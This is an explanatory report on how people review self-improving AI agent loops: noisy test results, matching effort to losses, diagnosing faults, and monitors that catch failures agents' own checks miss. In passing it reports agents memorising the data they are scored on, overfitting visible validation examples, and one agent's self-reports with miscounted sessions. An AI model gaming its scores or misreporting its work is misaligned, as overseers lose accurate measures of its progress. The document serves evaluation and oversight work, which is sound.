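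Sun and colleagues tried this over 200 rounds of a language model revising a program that classifies forest cover. None of the changes accepted under their rule were false improvements, compared with up to 20.7% under other rules, and the final program performed almost as well as the best alternative. But they had at least 2,000 test examples, and a company with forty test bookings would rarely be able to accept any change by round 20.

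Reuse isn't always this harmful. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews evidence that improvements on much-used benchmarks have largely carried over to new test sets. But in its own stress tests, agents that could see individual validation examples and were told to maximise the score aggressively found gains that disappeared without access to those examples.

The choice of agent also matters. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two agents worked in identical loops. One memorised the data it was scored on, while the other avoided such tricks. Adding one paragraph that disclosed a held-out set ended the literal memorisation. Telling the agent that hidden cases exist is therefore an easy precaution, provided it can't see them.

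The reviewer should also reserve some cases for the arc review alone, record every use, and replace them once their results have influenced the loop. This is fairly easy at the clinics, because each week's appointments are cases the agent has not seen.

### Telling a trend from noise

Suppose the clinic agent solves 40 of 50 test tasks in May and 34 of 50 in June. Its success rate has fallen from 80% to 68%, a difference of 0.12. If the results are independent, the standard error of that difference is

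√(0.80 × 0.20/50 + 0.68 × 0.32/50) ≈ 0.087.

The fall is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. If the agent had not changed, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would appear about one time in six. The reviewer can't tell from this whether the agent got worse. The company would need about 200 tasks in each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

If both months used the same fifty tasks, the reviewer can learn more by comparing the results task by task. For example, six tasks might have gone from success to failure and none the other way. Chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about 3% of the time. The totals would be the same if thirteen tasks got worse and seven got better, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time.

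An agent can solve a task one day and fail it the next, even when nothing has changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites 60,000 attempts at a standard coding benchmark, in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), detecting a typical improvement of two points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting one point takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

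*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that telling several coding agents apart on a single task would take 39 to 113 runs of each. When a loop keeps or drops a change after one run, the decision is often little better than chance. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) compares four methods for improving agents. One run per method identified the best one 51–73% of the time on three benchmarks and 33% on a fourth, compared with 25% for picking at random.

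Real outcomes are noisy too. If the clinics lose about thirty appointments a week, and each loss is independent, the weekly count will typically vary by about √30, or five to six. A fall from 30 in one week to 23 in the next is only about one standard error. A similar fall over longer periods, from 120 in four weeks to 90 in the next four, is about two. Both comparisons become less certain if losses come in clusters, such as when one clinic has a bad week. If the agent repaired the fault behind most of the losses, the count should drop to a handful, which would be clear without a statistical test.

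Noise also weakens the simplest out-of-band gate, which keeps any change followed by a better result. That rule was safe in Park and Choi's simulator because the count had no noise. With the clinics' weekly figures, the same gate would keep almost half of the useless changes it tested, because a useless change has nearly an even chance of being followed by a better week. The company's target statement avoids this problem by using the trend over eight weeks.

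## Judging whether effort went to the right problems

If lost appointments fall from thirty a week to twenty-five, the software company has evidence of progress, but it still doesn't know whether the same forty sessions would have done more good elsewhere. To find out, the reviewer lists the known problems, estimates how much harm each one does, and compares that with the number of sessions spent on it. Finally, the reviewer asks how much good one more session on each problem would have done.

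### Comparing effort with losses

In a later month at the clinics, the company knows about the lost appointments, but the agent still chooses its own tickets. The reviewer draws up a list of problems from phone calls and the booking database as well as the ticket queue, because the queue alone would leave out problems that never became tickets. The list will still omit problems that nobody has noticed, and finding those takes other methods.

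The costs need a common unit. This illustration uses hours of patients' and receptionists' time:

| Problem | Estimated loss in the month | Share of loss | Sessions | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost appointments | 130 cases at 50 minutes, about 110 hours | 55% | 4 | 10% |
| Slow export | 600 exports at 4 minutes, 40 hours | 20% | 20 | 50% |
| Wrong dates in letters | 90 letters at 20 minutes, 30 hours | 15% | 10 | 25% |
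| Slow search page | 1,200 searches at 1 minute, 20 hours | 10% | 6 | 15% |

If lᵢ is a problem's share of the loss and eᵢ its share of the effort, half the sum of the absolute differences measures the mismatch:

D = ½ Σ |eᵢ − lᵢ| = ½ (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.45.

D is 0 when the shares match and 1 when all the effort goes to problems that cause no loss. Here, 18 of the 40 sessions would have to move to another problem for the shares to match. The formula halves the sum because moving a session lowers one problem's share of effort and raises another's by the same amount.

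The figure of 0.45 is an illustration, not a standard, and it depends heavily on the reviewer's choices. If a lost appointment wastes 20 minutes instead of 50, D falls by half. If the reviewer puts lost appointments and the slow export into one category called "core features", D falls to 0.15, even though the agent did the same work. It therefore makes sense to set the categories before counting sessions and to repeat the calculation with high and low estimates of the time lost. Sessions also vary in length, so the reviewer should check whether counting minutes or tokens instead gives a similar result. The reviewer should also list separately any harm that can't be measured in hours, such as a delayed diagnosis.

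### What one more session would have been worth

Effort doesn't have to match losses. Some large problems are beyond the agent's reach, and some small ones take an hour to fix. A rough ranking comes from

v = L × p / c,

where L is the monthly loss, p is the chance that an attempted fix works, and c is the number of sessions the attempt would take. The result is the expected number of hours saved each month per session spent. With invented but plausible guesses for p and c, the ranking looks like this:

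| Problem | L (hours) | p | c (sessions) | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates in letters | 30 | 0.80 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Slow search page | 20 | 0.90 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Slow export | 40 | 0.50 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Lost appointments | 110 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.3 |

The largest problem comes last. If the fault lies in another company's phone system, which the agent can't access, a 5% chance may be realistic and the agent was right to work on something else. (Half its sessions still went to the slow export, which ranks third.)

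But p can also be low because nobody has properly investigated the cause. Suppose one session of investigation has a one-in-four chance of finding it, and that a known cause would take four more sessions to fix, with an 80% chance of success. The expected saving is 0.25 × 0.8 × 110 = 22 hours a month, for an average of 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 sessions. That is 11 hours a month per session, nearly twice as much as for the wrong dates. So although trying to fix the lost appointments without knowing the cause is the worst use of the next session, investigating them is the best.

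L should be the loss that remains when the agent makes its choice. If the first twelve sessions on the export cut the wait from four minutes to one, the last eight could save at most 10 hours a month, so they look much worse than the average for all twenty.

The reviewer should also do the calculation twice, once with what the agent could have known at the time and once with what the company knows now. The first version is a fair test of the agent's choices, and the second is more useful for planning the next month.

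### Matching the repair to the fault

A loop can choose the right problem and still work on the wrong part of the system. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an improvement loop that tries to prevent this by diagnosing failures before it writes a repair. Nakajima tested it on an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. The agent can fail to find the relevant messages, find them but drop them for lack of space, or pass them to the model and still get a wrong answer. Better search can't fix the third fault, which Nakajima calls a failure of reconciliation.

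He ran the loop five times on samples from a set of 500 questions. In each run the loop diagnosed failures on 50 questions and tested promising changes on 100 others. Reconciliation accounted for 44 of the 64 diagnosed failures. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose by 5 to 10 percentage points in four runs and by 1 point in the fifth, mostly through new instructions on how to use the evidence. The loop also wrote 13 changes to how the search ranked messages and rejected 12 of them.

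This fits the idea that diagnosis directs effort well, but doesn't establish it. Nakajima never ran the loop without the diagnosis, and he notes that a loop given only the failed questions might have done as well. Changes to ranking may also be harder to write than instructions. The diagnosis relied on the benchmark's record of where the relevant messages were, which a working agent wouldn't have.

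In Nakajima's early runs, the loop at first wrote only ranking changes, partly because a setting still marked reconciliation as unfixable. Another bug kept new instructions from reaching the model under test, so they had no effect and the loop discarded them. Anyone reading only the scores would have concluded that instructions couldn't help. Before accepting a low p based on past failures, a reviewer should check that the attempted fixes took effect.

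The survey by Xu and colleagues sorts methods for improving agents by the part they change. Matching those parts to the faults they can cause gives a rough guide to choosing what to optimise:

| What the record shows | Part to change | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information, repeated tool errors | Interfaces | Clearer tool descriptions; filters that keep error messages |
| Unchecked steps, work done in a poor order | Workflow | New prompts or control code; a check before dependent steps |
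| The same lesson learned repeatedly | Memory and skills | A stored procedure, revised after use |
| The same poor behaviour despite good tools and instructions | The model | Further training |
| Repairs that rarely help | The optimiser | A better way to diagnose faults and test repairs |

The last row is the riskiest to act on. *VERSE* (2026) describes an optimiser that edits an agent's harness and can also revise its own procedures. One of these matches each group of failures to the parts of the harness that can and can't affect it. Xu and colleagues report that the agent's test accuracy was 39.20% at the start. It was 39.81% when the optimiser verified its changes but didn't revise itself, 31.79% when it revised itself without verification, and 41.05% when it did both. Each condition had only one run, so the small gains could be noise. The drop of more than seven points is less likely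 to be noise, but it also needs repeating.

More rounds of optimisation don't make up for poor diagnosis. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that extra rounds and testing helped only when the optimising model could propose good changes. The model did better with detailed evidence of failures than with heavily shortened traces.

### Signs of a misdirected loop

The reviewer often lacks good cost estimates, but the record may contain signs that the effort is going to the wrong place. Each of them also has an innocent explanation:

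| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault returns after being "fixed" | The agent treated a symptom | A different fault looks the same, or heavier use exposes more cases | Whether the original cause still operates |
| The agent prefers easy work | It picks whatever it can close | The hard work is waiting for someone, or the easy fixes are worth more per session | The ranking by v, and what was blocked |
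| Gains shrink | This line of work is nearly exhausted | The biggest faults went first, and the rest are harder | Whether another problem offers more |
| The agent repeats variants of one idea | It has no record of what failed, or no other ideas | A good idea often needs tuning | Whether each attempt uses the last result |
| The agent works on its own measurements | It is improving the score-keeping and neglecting the product | The measurements were wrong, and later choices depend on them | Whether the new measurements changed a decision |

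Groundwork can produce several of these signs at once. An agent that spends two weeks building a way to replay old bookings will close few tickets and show no gains, but it may then find the cause of the lost appointments in an afternoon. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) gives a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent writes a script for running tests in isolation and can then check patches that it couldn't check before.

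An agent could describe almost any two unproductive weeks as groundwork. The reviewer therefore needs a record from when the work began that states which later task the work should make possible and by what date. If the date passes and nothing has used the work, the groundwork explanation becomes much less convincing.

A fault can also seem to return by chance. If a fault appears in 20% of runs and the agent's repair does nothing, three test runs in a row will still be clean about half the time. The agent then records a fix in good faith, and the fault, which was never repaired, shows up again the following week. A repair can also break something else. Xu and colleagues cite a system for improving training environments in which applying every proposed repair caused regressions in other tasks 7.0% of the time, compared with 0.7% when the system checked repairs first. Checking increased token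 use by about 70%.

### When gains shrink

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured how quickly repeated repair stops helping. They gave a coding agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real faults from public software projects. Using two Claude models, three kinds of feedback and five runs per combination, they collected 1,650 runs and scored each attempt by the share of tests that passed. The table shows the average improvement on the best score so far:

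| Model | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku (weaker) | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Sonnet (stronger) | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

At most 2.9% of later rounds made the result worse, but with Haiku, more than half of the later rounds that ran left the score unchanged.

Part of the decline comes from the study's design. The loop stopped once a task passed, so solved tasks contributed zeros to later averages and the remaining tasks were harder. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point this out and say that a fair curve would require running every round on every task. Still, most of the benefit came early, which is a reasonable warning to a company that pays for four rounds on everything.

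Their second data set covers 401 sessions of AI-assisted work at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the amount of code changed fell from one commit to the next. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. People also make large changes first and polish afterwards, so a decline alone doesn't show whether an agent is stuck or finishing a job.

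What the loop does once gains have stopped matters more. In one of Nakajima's five runs, the loop accepted five changes to the model's instructions in a row, comparing each with the system just before it. On the held-out questions, the third change raised the score by 9 points, the fourth made no difference and the fifth raised it by 1 point. The final system scored only 1 point higher than the original. The gains didn't accumulate because later changes reworked questions that earlier ones had already addressed. The loop accepted any change that didn't lower the held-out score, so it kept accepting changes that made no detectable difference. Nakajima suggests a stricter threshold and a rule that stops the loop at a plateau, but hasn't tested either.

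*Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) describes a case that used more computing time, in which agents adjusted the settings of programs that check logical formulas. One search continued for 1,361 rounds and about 229 hours of measurement after its last accepted change. In a separate search, the agent worked out that the record it had to beat, 3,396, was partly luck. That score was the highest of ten runs with equivalent settings, which averaged 3,386 with a standard deviation of about 5.4. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an equally good configuration would beat the record in only about 3% of runs.

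The agent diagnosed the problem correctly, but the acceptance rule stayed the same and the search continued. A reviewer who saw only the wasted rounds might blame the agent's judgment, even though only the people who set the rule could change it.

### Repeated ideas and misplaced confidence

The most detailed evidence on how an agent's judgment changes over repeated iterations comes from *Rehearse*, a paper by two researchers at Tencent. It analysed public logs of agents that improved machine-learning code for 39 tasks based on published papers. In the first two iterations, 70% of the agents' changes helped. From the sixth iteration onwards, only 43% did, and the average gain had fallen from 3.6% to 0.3%.

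The researchers then tested whether language models could predict which changes would work. They built 366 pairs of proposed changes. In 296 of them one change had helped and the other hadn't, and in the rest both had helped but one had helped more. A judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and its verdict counted only if it chose the same change both times. The results are averages over three judge models:

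| Stage of the loop | Pairs that received a verdict | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Early, few earlier successes | 76% | 82.8% |
| Late, three or more earlier successes | 85% | 56.9% |
| Late, with a short record of similar past attempts | 77% | 83.5% |

Late in the loop, the judges gave more verdicts but were right only slightly more often than a coin toss. "Confidence" here means that a judge gave the same answer in both orders, not that it reported feeling sure. Later pairs may be harder for reasons unrelated to the loop's history, since nobody assigned changes to early or late stages at random. But the last row uses the same late pairs, so their difficulty alone can't explain why the judges did so badly without a record of earlier attempts.

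Giving the judges more history didn't always help. When they received the full list of past attempts, 70.8% of their late verdicts were correct. Adding explanations of past failures to the short record lowered their accuracy from 83.5% to 80.6%. For an arc review, this suggests giving a judge the few past attempts most similar to the one in question, with their measured results but without the agent's explanations of them.

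The researchers also built this into working loops and compared them with ordinary ones over 4,000 training runs. On a small language model, the ordinary loop improved the result by 7.1% on average and the new one by 10.7%. The new loop also did better on average in image classification and forecasting, where it finished ahead in nine of ten paired runs. The comparison counted training runs but not the extra judging.

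The same experiments show why a reviewer shouldn't treat every repeated idea as waste. Of the changes the improved loop kept, 87% belonged to families of ideas that had also produced failures. In one run, lowering a setting called weight decay from 0.2 to 0.15 didn't help, but raising it in three steps to 0.35 did. A rule against returning to weight decay after the first failure would have prevented all three gains.

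Repetition is more worrying if the agent has no way to learn from it. Bob (2026), an AI agent that works on open-source software and blogs about its own operation, describes a loop that records only the changes it keeps in *Karpathy's autoresearch has no memory. Here's what we added*. Once the easy gains were gone, Bob's version of the loop began "cycling through similar ineffective changes". In one case it spent several iterations editing code when the fault was in the testing software, which its edits couldn't fix. Bob then added a diagnosis step that runs after five rejections in a row and can stop the loop and report a fault outside the loop's reach. Bob doesn't report a test of how well the step works, and acknowledges that the loop still doesn't remember failed changes.

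### Bob's account of its own work

Bob's other posts cover a much longer arc and show two more of the signs, a preference for easy work and a lot of work on measurements. They are weak evidence because the agent wrote them about itself and they report few outcomes that anyone else measured. They're still worth reading as a field report, since few agents publish anything about how they chose their work over thousands of sessions.

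When all of Bob's main tasks were awaiting human review, it turned to other work. In *Zero NOOPs at 70% Blocked* (2026), Bob reports that 8 of its last 20 sessions went to infrastructure, which it calls "the easiest fallback". A reference page on its task selector, *CASCADE*, describes how a run of infrastructure sessions could continue because Bob found a reason for another each time, such as quarterly priorities or the smallest piece of work it could finish. The choice is partly excusable here, since Bob couldn't make the reviewers work faster.

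Bob's remedy is a rule that forces a change of category if one category takes more than 40% of sessions and another takes 5% or less. Eight sessions out of 20 is exactly 40%, so the rule as stated wouldn't have applied on those figures. More importantly, the rule enforces variety without considering value. It would do nothing in the clinic illustration, because every problem received at least 10% of the sessions. Even an equal split of ten sessions each would leave D at 0.30, and the lost appointments would still get a far smaller share of the effort than of the harm.

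The selector also depends on correct labels. In *When Your Task Selector Fixes Itself* (2026), Bob describes a check of the software that sorted its past sessions into categories:

| Category | Expected share | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (sorting incoming reports) | 15% | 45% |
| Code | 30% | 10% |
| Infrastructure | 15% | 5% |

The classifier looked for keywords, and the word "issue" appeared in almost every journal entry, so it labelled too much work as triage. Someone comparing Bob's effort with its problems would have wrongly concluded that triage dominated. Bob also found that a signal meant to change its priorities when work was blocked had never reached the selector, because two parts of the software used different names for the same number.

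Bob's check and repairs took up four consecutive sessions, which matches the last sign in the table. The work seems justified because the selector was using false information. Bob says the categories then came within 5% of manual labels, but the post doesn't show that better labels led to more useful work. Human researchers also sometimes have to pause other work to check their tools. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran their scoring software on 50 patches known to be correct, it marked 23 as failures. Without that check, they would have blamed the agent.

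An agent can also put too much effort into measurement. In *What Actually Works in Agent Self-Improvement*, the agent Bob describes building a system to measure how well its self-improvement methods were improving, and concludes that it wasn't worth the effort. The same post corrects an earlier count of Bob's sessions from about 1,300 to about 4,400, because the first count had covered only one of the programs Bob runs in. The post also breaks down "73 recorded sessions" by category, but the categories add up to 68. Because of errors like these, the logging software should count the sessions instead of the agent.

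### Asking people who know the problem

Loss and tractability are especially hard to estimate in research, where nobody knows in advance which idea will work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore relied on people who had spent months working on the same questions. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote the original papers grade the result as if reviewing for a leading conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect harmful shifts in incoming data, as in the research run that Transect's developers analysed.

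The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 in model credits and computing time for experiments. They completed nearly all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, but thought the agents chose their data and experiments poorly.

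The logs show that the agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, often after small tests on artificial data. It then spent most of its remaining time on a paper in which it argued that no such method worked. Neither agent returned to exploration, and both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

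Both agents could get automated reviews of their drafts, and these reviews contained many of the criticisms the human authors later made. But the reviews listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The loss column is meant to prevent this mistake by showing how much each problem matters, so that an agent has a reason to start with the largest. The agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats, narrowing their claims and running further experiments, but kept the same basic approach.

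A reviewer can't judge an agent's direction from the share of its budget that it spends. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, and that agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses and had little left for larger experiments or writing. This agent did test its ideas on real shifted data, but the researchers found many of the same weaknesses as in the original run, so unspent credits alone don't explain them.

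The findings call for caution. The study covers two questions and five runs, including two pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed one of them towards a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also disagree among themselves about whether the cause was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or getting locked into an early belief. The early narrowing is easier to verify than any of these explanations, because it appears in the timing of the runs.

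The clinic company could use part of this design with little effort. An engineer who knows the booking system could write down how they would have divided the month's forty sessions, using only what was known at the start, before seeing the agent's choices. If the engineer would have spent fifteen sessions on lost appointments and the agent spent four, the company has a specific disagreement to investigate. The engineer may be wrong, so the company would then compare the engineer's reasons and estimates with the agent's.

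## Finding problems the agent never reported

The engineer who divides up a month of sessions can only assign them to problems that somebody has noticed. If a fault left no trace in the tickets, error messages or agent's notes, the engineer assigns no sessions to it and doesn't count it as neglected. The lost appointments were nearly missed this way, because the only sign of them in the queue was three vague tickets.

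Agents' own reports will tend to overstate the share of faults that come with an error message, because agents notice those faults more often. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six language models 24 multi-step tasks and injected one fault into each run. When a tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in only 58.8%. The true rate of noticing wrong values is probably lower, because the agents reported problems in 26.8% of the baseline runs, partly because the test environments produce errors of their own.

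*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 faults that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days in a personal-assistant system that Wu operates. A person reading the system's output found about 70% of them, while thousands of automated tests and checks kept passing. This contrast is partly due to Wu counting only faults that the automated checks had missed at first. Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught them. None would have been fully caught, and in 12 cases the checks had never covered the relevant aspect of the system. The evidence comes from one system, and Wu classified the incidents with the help of an AI model.

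### Measuring missed and repairable failures

In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting tested whether agents that improve a program also write checks that report when the program stops working. The programs covered five domains: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, a simulated online service that adds and removes servers as demand changes (autoscaling), and AppWorld, where a program compiles a daily report from several applications. Most of the main results come from programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

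A finished program runs without a language model monitoring it. Some program formats required the agent to list the assumptions behind its rules and write a check for each. At every step, a check returns "confirmed", "contradicted" or no verdict. In most domains, the program raises an alarm once a check has returned "contradicted" at least three times and more often than "confirmed". The improvement loop chose which new versions to keep based only on their task scores, so it didn't reward good checks.

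The researchers then froze the programs and changed their environments. In one Seaquest change, for example, the left and right controls swapped places. Isolated sessions that hadn't seen the programs wrote all but nine of the changes, and the researchers kept a change only if they judged the task still possible. They used these definitions:

- A program fails under a change if it keeps less than half of its original score, averaged over ten episodes and measured by an independent evaluator.
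- The checks miss a failure if they raise an alarm in fewer than half of those episodes.
- The agent repairs a failure if, called back without being told what changed, it brings the program back to at least half of its original score.

For each failure u in the set of failures F, let d_u be 1 if the checks detect it and 0 if they miss it, and let r_u be 1 if the agent repairs it when called and 0 if it can't. The share of failures that the checks miss and the agent could have repaired is

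G = (1/|F|) Σ (1 − d_u) r_u.

Suppose the clinic agent has written small programs that send reminders and copy bookings into doctors' calendars, and that changes in other companies' software cause ten failures. The checks raise an alarm for three of them. The company asks the agent to repair all ten anyway, and it repairs two of the three that raised an alarm and six of the seven that didn't. The checks missed 70% of the failures, the agent repaired 80%, and G = 6/10 = 0.6. Better checks could therefore lead to six more repairs, while an agent that repaired every failure the existing checks catch would add only one.

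### What the agents' own checks missed

The researchers compared the agents' checks with two alternatives. The outcome rule raises an alarm when the program's count of successes, such as rescued divers, falls below half of its average over 20 normal episodes. The general monitor learns the usual ranges of many recorded statistics from the same 20 episodes and raises an alarm when some of them leave those ranges. The table gives the results for Codex's programs:

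| Domain | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor | Working programs on which general monitor raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| Autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

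The last column counts cases in which the environment had changed but the program still worked. The general monitor detects harmless changes as well as harmful ones, so following up all of its alarms would waste a lot of work. Its perfect detection in Craftax is worthless because it also raised an alarm there on 68% of days when nothing had changed.

The outcome rule has a low miss rate partly because it closely resembles the definition of failure. But that also makes the agents' checks look worse, because outside AppWorld, a program could read its own success count while running, and Codex could have written this rule in one line.

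Codex repaired most of the failures that had raised no alarm: 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs that had no checks. Among programs with checks, G was 48%, 64% and 89% in the three domains. For two weaker models, G in autoscaling was only 9–10%, because most of their repairs failed.

To measure the effect of the missed alarms, the researchers replayed ten-day Seaquest deployments in which the environment changed before day 4. The failing programs achieved 35% of their normal total when the agent was never called, 46% when their own checks called it, and 81% when the general monitor did. Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer while still relying on the programs' own checks added only one percentage point. The replay allowed one repair session per deployment, and an early false alarm could use it up. If early false alarms don't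 use up the session, the general monitor's advantage shrinks from 35 percentage points to 21.

### Why the checks raised no alarm

One Codex program for Seaquest had a check that touching a diver adds one to the number of divers on board. After one change to the game, divers turned and swam away from the submarine. It never touched a diver again, so the check never produced a result. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, yet none of the program's checks flagged a problem in any of the ten episodes. The check was correct, but it didn't test whether the submarine could still reach a diver.

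The clinic software could have the same kind of gap. A test that a new booking appears in the database passes every day, but it doesn't check what happens to the booking when the patient changes their phone number.

The records usually contained evidence of the failure. When the researchers added 32 randomly chosen statistics to the Seaquest programs' own checks, the share of failures missed fell from 52% to 4%, with little change in false alarms. Counting how often each check applied also helped. A rule based only on unusual numbers of contradictions missed 61% of the Seaquest failures. Adding unusual numbers of confirmations to the rule reduced this to 15%, with false alarms in about 4% of unchanged episodes. The researchers chose these settings on the same data they used to measure these results. With the same settings, the second rule missed 11–20% of failures in other Codex programs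 and 48% in programs by six other models.

### Telling the agent what its checks are for

The researchers also gave new Codex sessions an extra paragraph of instructions, which said that nobody would watch the program after deployment and that only a broken assumption could bring the agent back to repair it. The share of failures that the checks missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld.

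All 16 of the informed Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening within some time limit, and none of the 16 programs written under the standard instructions did. Without these progress checks, the informed programs would have missed 70% of failures, about as many as before. An AppWorld program can't directly check whether its report is correct, so Codex compared different ways of getting the same information, such as a filtered list and the full list with the same filter applied afterwards. The improvement in Seaquest came with more false alarms, which rose from 6% to 10% of unchanged episodes.

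Three open models didn't benefit in the same way. In AppWorld, Qwen3.8-27B's miss rate fell only from 94% to 84%, while gemma-4-31B's rose from 86% to 100%. Mistral-Medium-3.5's rose from 51% to 87%, but the 51% is misleadingly low because half of its original programs raised an alarm every day.

The wording of the request also matters. In its Seaquest sessions, Codex was also asked to write separate monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number. Those monitors missed no failures, but they raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged episodes. In Kraishan's experiment, adding a line to the prompt asking the agent to check each tool result had no measurable effect on how often it noticed faults. It therefore seems worth telling an agent what its checks are for, then testing whether they work.

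### Limits of the experiment

The environment changes were artificial and often drastic, such as swapping left and right, which real software rarely does. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) found that monitors developed on injected failures worked poorly on natural ones, catching only one of three fabricated results. But a simple check for completion caught all seven runs that had stopped early without an error. These samples are small, but they're a reason not to expect the miss rates in the table at a real company.

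Just five of the 25 changes in the first Seaquest set caused 187 of its 295 failures, counting programs with and without checks. When the researchers pooled all the standard programs and allowed for the small number of changes, the uncertainty intervals for the miss rate started at 40% in Seaquest, 44% in autoscaling and 8% in Kangaroo. AppWorld's interval was the only one entirely above 50%.

Another weakness of the AppWorld result is that the researchers saw how few failures they had and then loosened the rule for which changes to include. Their first definition of failure gave no failures. Their second, which required the whole report to be correct, gave 18, still below their minimum of 20. The figures in the table use the looser rule. The researchers then registered the looser rule before repeating the test with 16 new Codex programs, whose checks missed 95% of 112 failures. This replication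 makes it much less likely that the result depends on a convenient definition.

The researchers registered 120 predictions, of which 69 held, 36 failed, 14 were undetermined and one held for four of five models. For example, they predicted that Codex would still miss many failures after learning what its checks were for. Publishing the whole list makes their account more trustworthy. It also shows that even people who study these checks closely often couldn't predict how the checks would behave.

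Unlike a frozen program, the clinic agent has a chance in each session to notice something odd in its own results. Its miss rate could be higher or lower than a frozen program's, but the experiment still gives reviewers a good reason to look for evidence that the agent's own checks don't cover.

### Comparing outcomes with a reference period

A reviewer can adapt the outcome rule by choosing a period when the service worked normally and comparing later weeks with it. The clinic company, for example, might compare how many patients arrive to find that their confirmed appointment is missing. The reviewer doesn't need a theory about what could have gone wrong to make this comparison.

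The comparison fails if the fault was already there in the reference period. If the clinics have lost thirty appointments a week since they installed the software, thirty looks normal. The reviewer then has to compare the count with the written target of fewer than two, or with clinics that use other software.

An alarm threshold based on lost appointments works better than one based on successful ones. If the clinics book 3,000 appointments a week and the number lost rises from fifteen to thirty, losses have doubled, but 99% of appointments are still intact, so an alarm set to go off when successes halve would not go off.

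The reviewer can also watch for unusual changes in other quantities, such as how long sessions last or how often a test runs. Most of these changes may be harmless, so the reviewer should check whether outcomes changed at the same time before using any sessions for a repair.

### Reading sessions that raised no alarm

Hospitals also have to look for harm that nobody reported. At a Swedish hospital described in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014), reviewers read 20 randomly chosen patient records every month for four years and compared what they found with the staff's voluntary reports. They looked for "triggers", clues such as an abnormal laboratory value, and then decided whether the patient had been harmed. A 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid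 patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, concluded that voluntary reporting finds only about 4% of the harmful events that trigger-based review finds.

That figure doesn't apply to agents, since nurses and software have different reasons for not reporting problems. But it shows that there can be a lot of harm even when there are few reports.

Each month, the clinic company could sample sessions that raised no alarm and ended normally. A reviewer who read only the transcripts would probably find every step reasonable, as the senior engineer did. The reviewer should therefore compare the agent's closing claim with evidence from outside the session. For a ticket closed as "cannot reproduce", that could mean phoning the clinic a week later to ask whether the problem had come back. Small samples will still miss rare faults, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

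A monitor can suggest which sessions to read first. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that even a good monitor produces many false alarms when failures are rare, and they recommend using it to rank runs for review rather than replace the review. They also found that much of such monitors' reported success comes from simple patterns, such as failing runs being longer. A monitor that relies on length might give a low rank to sessions in which the clinic agent gave up quickly, so the reviewer should also read some sessions from the bottom of the ranking.

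### Complaints from outside the log

Users sometimes notice a fault before tests reveal it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in March and April 2026. When users began to complain, neither staff use nor the company's tests initially reproduced the problems. One change was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, and users found the agent forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews had missed the bug, as had several kinds of automated test.

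Another change added an instruction for the model to keep its answers short. It passed weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. The three changes affected different users at different times, so users' complaints looked inconsistent and were hard to tell apart from the usual ones.

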